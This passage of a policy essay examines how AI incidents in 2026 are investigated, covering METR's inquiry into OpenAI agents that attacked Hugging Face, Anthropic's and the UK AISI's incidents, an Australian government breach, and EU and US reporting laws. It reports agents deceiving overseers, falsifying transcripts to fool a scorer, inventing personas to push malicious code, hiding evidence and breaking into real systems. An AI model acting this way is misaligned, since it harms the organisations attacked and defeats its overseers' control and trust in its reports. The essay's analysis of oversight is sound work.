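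The team also had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the team could read what the agents had written and could not test how they would behave in different circumstances. A few supervised experiments on an isolated computer might have been safe enough, but the terms would still have excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

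### Relying on a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The three investigators could not have read them all in six days, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, to search, classify and summarise the records. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

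The European Court of Human Rights once criticised a prosecutor for relying heavily on information from the gendarmes implicated in a death. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is imperfect, because a fresh copy of a model has no career to protect and no memory of what other copies did. But it may share the other copies' habits of judgment, and the team saw signs of this. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

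The team had no specific evidence that either agent meant to mislead anyone, and ordinary mistakes may have been the bigger problem. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents together produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but often had to rely on the agents' descriptions of what a transcript contained. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them, though they had no way to confirm it.

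This weakness affects the report's best-known finding. To work out why agents had joined the attack, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 that joined around the busiest time. It labelled about 60 per cent as mainly wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 per cent as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, so the exact split may be wrong. The broader conclusion that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer is more secure, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and their written reasoning often focused on the scorer. OpenAI's first explanation was partly right but incomplete, since most of the 100 agents also showed some interest in finding solutions.

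With more time, people could have read a random sample of transcripts in full and compared their conclusions with the model's. Another developer's model could also have repeated part of the work. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, but running an openly available model on OpenAI's computers would have avoided that problem. Neither check would have caught everything, but both would have helped readers judge how far to trust the summaries.

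### Redactions and the drafting

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The team's private report to OpenAI included over a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main research model had been trained and used, which might have helped readers understand the model's behavior.

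The researchers marked many of the cuts and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But OpenAI decided what counted as intellectual property, and no judge or other outsider could overrule it.

OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the team revised the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. This went beyond a right of reply, because changes in emphasis and tone can affect what readers remember even if the facts stay the same.

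Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The footnote is honest and useful to readers, but it doesn't identify which passages would have been different. On the Dogger Bank commission, the Russian admiral reportedly had to threaten not to sign before his colleagues softened their wording. OpenAI needed no such threat, because the researchers already had a reason to be careful. A published list of the changes OpenAI had requested, with the confidential details removed, would have helped readers judge how much OpenAI's influence mattered.

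OpenAI received at least six versions of the outside report before publication. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and the terms did not allow the team to check the claims in it. The team did not confirm OpenAI's account, though a reader could easily assume it had, because OpenAI's report drew partly on the team's work and the two came out together. The team did not test, for example, OpenAI's claim that it had improved its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

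### Was it independent?

Some critics said the investigation was not independent in any sense. They pointed out that OpenAI had set the questions, could cut the text, and could decline to invite the researchers back if it disliked what they wrote. They thought the company was taking credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it. Several praised the researchers but criticized the terms they worked under.

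METR argued in its defence that OpenAI had voluntarily brought outsiders into a live investigation, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. The researchers had disclosed the limits of their work in detail. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics are right that the inquiry as a whole was not free from OpenAI's control. The company controlled its scope and most of its access to evidence, and strongly influenced the published text. But the inquiry did have some independence. The three researchers did not work for OpenAI, pressed for better evidence, and published findings that made the incident look considerably worse than the company's first explanation had. In *Tunç*, the European Court looked at whether investigators had followed obvious lines of inquiry and avoided relying too much on suspects' accounts. The team did well on the first,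 within the inquiry's scope, and was at least candid about its problems with the second.

Its findings are therefore fairly trustworthy on the seven questions it could answer, but they provide very little evidence about whether OpenAI had managed the risk responsibly.

METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for analysing the evidence, much as NASA paid for the *Columbia* investigation, and the researchers did not personally profit from them. This financial support was less troubling than the team's practical dependence on OpenAI. The team needed the company to switch off safety filters that interfered with its analysis of hacking, and to raise the limit on how much text it could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI did both, but a less cooperative company could have severely slowed the work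 without refusing anything outright.

METR also depends on the developers for future work. It has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others for years. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, but that they provide it with access and tokens. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate at all, unlike the NTSB in the door plug investigation, where Boeing needed the agency's permission to take part.

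One critic argued that the researchers should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that important events lay outside the period they were examining. That seems worse, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But a team that is never willing to withdraw has less influence over the terms. It could agree beforehand that it may stop at any time and publish its reasons, so that a company would face some consequence for withholding what the team needs.

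The value of this precedent depends on which parts other companies copy. OpenAI's willingness to add evidence and extend the visit is worth copying, but another developer could just as easily point out that METR had already accepted narrow dates and a broad right to redact.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to search its own test records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during testing. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company planned to have METR carry out an independent review.

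Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it led them to a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other cases as serious. As at OpenAI, one of the developer's own models did much of the checking, but preparing for an outside review had improved the evidence before the review began.

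Anthropic also announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR. The investigation covers all four incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR would have eight weeks and could examine transcripts from outside the incident period. Employees would be allowed to share confidential information with METR.

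These terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's. Eight weeks leaves time for people to check an AI model's work, and the wider dates should let METR see whether the incidents were part of a pattern. Employees' freedom could matter even more, since they may know about warnings that never appeared in a transcript. But both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic can still end the work after eight weeks.

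METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models. The terms of these reviews varied considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed their text. They expected different terms in future. A veto is more worrying than a right to redact, because readers may never learn that a suppressed review existed and can't tell from the published reviews how often companies use a veto.

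Anthropic could redact non-public information from a second review, published on 5 November, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether important findings depended on it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up.

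METR said the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the speed-up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, and METR was still able to publish its disagreement, but readers have to take its more detailed estimates largely on trust.

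The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted on 8 November that this work was separate from the investigation of the break-ins. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended around 4 November. METR does not appear to have published any results from the investigation by 8 November.

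## What powers exist to investigate AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let METR investigate. The European Union and some American states now require developers to report serious AI incidents, but these reports are of limited use if nobody can check them. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, said that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

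### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, severe damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider itself must then investigate the incident. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

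That last rule protects evidence, but the authorities still start with an account written by the company whose product failed. They can then demand documents, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so the reporting duty will apply to little before then.

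Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers called for a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to carry one out or what information to use.

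Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those METR had at OpenAI, though the Act does not let the Commission make employees testify under oath.

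The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the others ran on a model it had already released. OpenAI could therefore argue that most of the incident fell outside these rules.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. But the panel cannot compel a developer to hand over information. It has to ask the Commission to demand it, and the Commission can decline. This would be most awkward if the Commission had ignored a warning before an incident. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives.

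### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office reviews the reports, but the Act gives it no power to summon witnesses or inspect a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

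It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their own transcripts, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that nothing close to a catastrophe followed.

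New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could build up expertise that California's emergency planners are unlikely to have. But both states depend on the developer to notice an incident and decide that it meets the legal definition.

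### Audits and investigations

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Congress is considering a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

An audit checks a company against a standard, usually on a schedule. An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong and works back to its causes, including causes that no standard anticipated. If a developer's safety plan requires it to test agents in an isolated environment, an auditor can check that the environment exists and that staff follow the procedure. If agents escape, an investigator has to find out which flaw they used, who had seen earlier signs of trouble and why nobody stopped the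 test. An escape can happen even after the company has passed an audit in which the auditor made no mistakes.

Audits can still help investigators, because they leave a dated record of what the company knew. But an auditor who approved the safeguards has a reason to conclude that the safeguards were not at fault, so the firm that audited the company shouldn't also investigate the incident.

### What developers have offered

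On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump had also asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

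Earlier in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators already working inside a company would know its systems when something went wrong, and might see warnings that the company would not disclose later. But they might also become witnesses. If an embedded evaluator had missed a warning, or had reported it and been ignored, someone else would need to investigate.

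On shorter visits in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR says that four developers could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed in its industry-wide risk report that year, but had no editorial control. That gave them less influence over the text than OpenAI had over the Hugging Face report. However, a developer can withdraw any of these offers of access, and would be most tempted to do so after a serious incident.

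### Two proposals for a federal board

On 18 November 2026, Republican Representative Morgan Luttrell and Democratic Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board would look for the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend changes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it could not regulate anyone or assign civil or criminal liability, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. The bill also provides for rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

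ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would choose incidents using published criteria, and that attacks linked to AI would be eligible. Published criteria would make it harder for the board to avoid an embarrassing case without explanation. Neither publication mentions subpoena power. Without it, the board would depend on companies' consent, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

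Another problem is that the board would belong to Homeland Security, a department it might need to criticise, for example if CISA had missed a warning. The NTSB was in a similar position before 1974. Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could not abolish a board that Congress had created. It might still control the new board's staff and money.

A bill that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced in September is closer to the NTSB model. The president would appoint five board members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, no more than three of them from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. Like the ROOT CAUSE board, it would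 not assign legal fault. It would have to publish its findings and recommendations (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*).

Markey's board would concentrate on federal computer systems and critical infrastructure, so it might have to decide whether an attack on a private company such as Hugging Face was important enough to investigate. A simpler rule would let the board take any case in which an AI system broke into an outside organisation.

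Neither bill had become law by early December, and each will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. This improves the prospects of a board with subpoena powers, but Trump could still veto a bill to create one.

### What developers would have to report

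A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about, and several other bills would require developers to report incidents. The table compares the main reporting deadlines in those bills with those already in law.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | National authorities | 15 days, less for the gravest incidents |
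| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's Act | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | State government | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Commerce Department | 7 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |
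| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Proposed | Defense Department | 72 hours for acute national security risks |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Exempting tests is reasonable because developers provoke bad behaviour in them all the time, and nobody could read a report on every case. But the exemption should end when an agent leaves the test and enters someone else's computers.

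Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, handles this better. It would require developers to report events that include models trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. The Defense Department bill would apply only to the department's largest AI suppliers and is mainly about espionage, theft and sabotage, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

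The length of a reporting deadline can matter. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. If OpenAI found out as late as 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired a week before that message, but a 15-day deadline would still have been running. A report to an American or European regulator might not have reached Australia, so a reporting law should also require the developer to tell the victim.

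Congress might also weaken the state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would, but she had not yet published the wording.

### Logs, models and interviews

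In *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026, METR recommends that developers record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. With that many cases, it would be necessary to select which ones to investigate in depth.

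In METR's proposed investigation, researchers would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes. Particular training runs might have rewarded the behaviour, or it might have emerged unexpectedly. The developer's planned remedy might not address either possibility.

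For a full investigation, outside researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce what it did. They would also need interviews with staff and either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They would use AI classifiers to search the training data and estimate how often similar incidents had happened during training. The most thorough investigations could include ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

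Running the model matters because a transcript shows only what an agent did in one set of circumstances. If investigators gave OpenAI's model only tasks it could solve and it still attacked, the impossible tasks in the original test would be a weaker explanation. Ablation normally requires training a model again, which is much more expensive than running the model, so investigators might have to use a smaller model and accept a less certain answer.

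On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. A week later METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. Investigators need to know whether an agent could have edited the log, a difficulty the NTSB doesn't have with a flight recorder. Ideally they would also have a copy that no agent could reach.

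Ezell and colleagues give a fuller account of what developers should keep. They divide the causes of an incident into system factors, which come from how people trained and built the agent; contextual factors, such as its task and tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send a user's private data to a stranger. The hidden text would be a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for such text a system factor, and the agent's failure to recognise the trick a cognitive error.

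Each explanation requires different evidence. Activity logs can show what the agent read, how it reasoned and what it did. Documentation of the system and access to it can show how the developer trained the agent and what instructions it had. Information about the agent's tools can reveal excessive permissions or a security flaw. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

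Logs alone would often be insufficient. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Conversation logs could show the flattery, but finding the cause would require information about the changes and probably experiments with the model. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. Earlier research cited in the paper found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour, so investigators need to know how the developer trained it.

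The three kinds of evidence do not include staff interviews, although the paper draws on a method from aviation that looks for failures of supervision and organisation as well as individual errors. METR's proposal includes interviews, but its questions are mostly about the models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House hearing on 2 December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. An investigation should therefore also obtain internal messages, records of earlier warnings and testimony from the managers who could have stopped the test. Compulsory powers would make the most difference in obtaining this evidence, because developers are less likely to volunteer it than transcripts.

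### Objections to compulsory investigation

Chilson instead concluded from his point about human decisions that the government should first use existing laws, including the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law requires intent, and in many of these incidents no person had told the agent to break in, as Johnson points out. Even a successful prosecution would be narrower than an investigation, because it would establish whether someone had committed a crime but might never cover the training that produced the behaviour.

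Burlison also worried that a regulation could take two or three years to write and be out of date when it took effect. That is a good objection to detailed technical standards, but a weaker one to a power to demand records and question witnesses, which should remain useful when the technology changes.

Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets such as training methods, some of which an agent's raw reasoning may reveal. As with Cabinet papers and intelligence reports, this is mainly a reason to limit publication. But California goes too far by publishing only anonymised summaries, because outsiders cannot judge from them how a particular company handled an incident.

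The security objection is harder to answer. Transcripts of an attack may describe flaws that nobody has fixed, and a stolen model could do far more damage than a leaked memo. Outside investigators are also targets. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the models there. But the developer would then control the computers they used, so the law would need to penalise obstruction.

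Compulsion might also make companies less open. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records and chose to disclose them. A developer that expects every disclosure to bring subpoenas may search less carefully. This is probably the best argument for keeping investigations separate from punishment, as both federal bills do. Markey's bill would also create a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. But voluntary reporting works poorly for the worst incidents, where a company has the most to lose, so companies should be required to report those and penalized if they don't.

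Finally, few people can do this work. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory government testing, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government is short of specialists too, and one of the bills introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would recruit some to CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. Many of these recruits would have worked for a developer under investigation, or would hope to later, so recusal rules would matter. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a federal body could work with groups such as METR. With public money and a subpoena, METR's researchers could do much the same work as they do now without asking the developer's permission.

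## An inquiry into an AI incident that implicates a developer and a state

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside companies in tests the developers were responsible for. A government that runs the test, or owns the computers an agent breaks into, also has its own conduct to explain. Both situations occurred in the summer of 2026.

### A state body investigates its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

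On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI said it had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

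In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version, claiming it had fixed a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

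AISI designed the test, held the transcripts, and decided which actions counted as misconduct. Its account is still fairly candid. It admitted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, that nobody was monitoring the runs live, and that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. It also reported that agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. That finding moves some of the blame from AISI's test to the models, so an outsider should check it.

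An outsider should also be careful when comparing the two models' figures. AISI reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and later agents found and reused them. The runs were therefore not independent, and one agent's behaviour may account for much of the difference.

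AISI published a 35-page technical report, which lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It includes extracts from the agents' reasoning, but readers have to trust AISI's selection. AISI and GitHub also removed what the agent had left on the site. This protected other users, but anyone checking the story now depends on the copies the two organisations kept.

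AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. It was also continuing to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in whether people blame the model or the test. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* points out that AISI gets its access to models through voluntary agreements with the developers. There is no sign that this softened AISI's report, but AISI is not an ideal judge of the developers because it needs their goodwill.

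### The breach of an Australian government portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. A 15-day reporting deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have expired two weeks before that email.

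The government was slow as well. Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The public knows this because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

OpenAI investigated its own records and used its own models to do much of the reading. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia, the agency with the unread email, had its own security team examine its vulnerable portal. The government also ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements, run by the prime minister's department with five other bodies. Services Australia was one of the five, according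 to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the report itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, nevertheless said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Nobody outside the government can check whether he summarised it fairly. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

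Kwon spoke to a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and gave two plausible reasons for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that OpenAI had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

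The committee obtained useful admissions at the hearing but could not test the most important factual claim, that OpenAI had found no evidence of the agent opening patient records. OpenAI could check its transcripts and Services Australia its server logs, but the committee would have needed both, and people who could read them. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The European Court's rule in *Jordan*, that authorities must act without waiting for a complaint, covers deaths rather than data breaches.

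### A hypothetical: the port in state Y

The following case is invented. State X's cyber agency pays a developer based in X to test whether an unreleased model can break into a copy of a port's computer network. The model's agents get onto the internet and wipe the scheduling servers of a real port in state Y, so ships wait outside the port for four days. X says it was an accident, but Y suspects that X used the test as cover for an attack.

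The agency wrote the agents' task, part of which is secret. The developer ran the model on its own computers. The port, which was the victim, had known for months about the flaw that let the agents in. All three could therefore lose something from a thorough inquiry.

### Members

Under present arrangements, nobody would appoint one inquiry to cover the whole incident. X might ask its own AI institute to review the test, the developer would search its records and perhaps bring in METR, and Y would examine the port. These investigations could easily reach different conclusions, as the American and Spanish boards did after the *Maine* exploded.

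The Dogger Bank commission offers a better model. X and Y would each name one member, three members would come from elsewhere, and a majority would decide. The developer would send engineers to help gather facts, as Boeing does in an NTSB investigation, but would have no vote.

Finding the three neutral members would be hard, because most qualified people have ties to a developer, and state institutes like AISI rely on developers for access. Strict recusal rules would shrink the pool further. X and Y could make the search easier by agreeing on a list of candidates before any incident, when neither knows which candidates would favour it. They would also need an outsider to choose from the list if they later disagreed.

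### Scope

X could limit an inquiry into its own agency, and the developer could refuse to discuss anything beyond the terms it had accepted. The easiest compromise would be to study only the AI agents, which would embarrass fewer people. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation had roughly that effect.

The inquiry should also ask who approved the test's connection to the internet, what the developer's staff had noticed in earlier runs, why the port had left the flaw open and how quickly everyone passed on a warning. That last question has to cover the victim's government too, as the Australian emails show. Britain and Russia found suitable wording in 1904, when they let their commission blame people of any nationality without presuming anyone guilty.

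An inquiry this broad would take longer and give X more reason to refuse. The commission could first determine, perhaps within 60 days, whether anyone in X intended the agents to damage the port, because uncertainty about intent could turn an accident into a conflict. METR has similarly suggested a narrow investigation of the basic facts before a full one. X might lose interest once it had been cleared, so the founding agreement should commit both states to the full inquiry as well.

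### Evidence

The developer would hold the transcripts and the model, X would hold the contract and the secret instructions, and Y would hold the damaged servers and network logs. No existing body could compel all three to hand over their evidence.

Some evidence might disappear within hours, because everyone's priority would be to stop the attack. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using. The agents built a new one within days. Wiping the board was sensible to try, but staff should copy a system before they clean it and give the copy to someone outside the company.

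Investigators can protect the copy with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The closest precedent is the reading of flight 752's recorders in France instead of Iran. That took six months, but the agreement for an AI incident should allow only days. Copying is risky because an attack may continue during the copying, and the copies may contain working instructions for breaking into a port.

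#### Records that an agent may have altered

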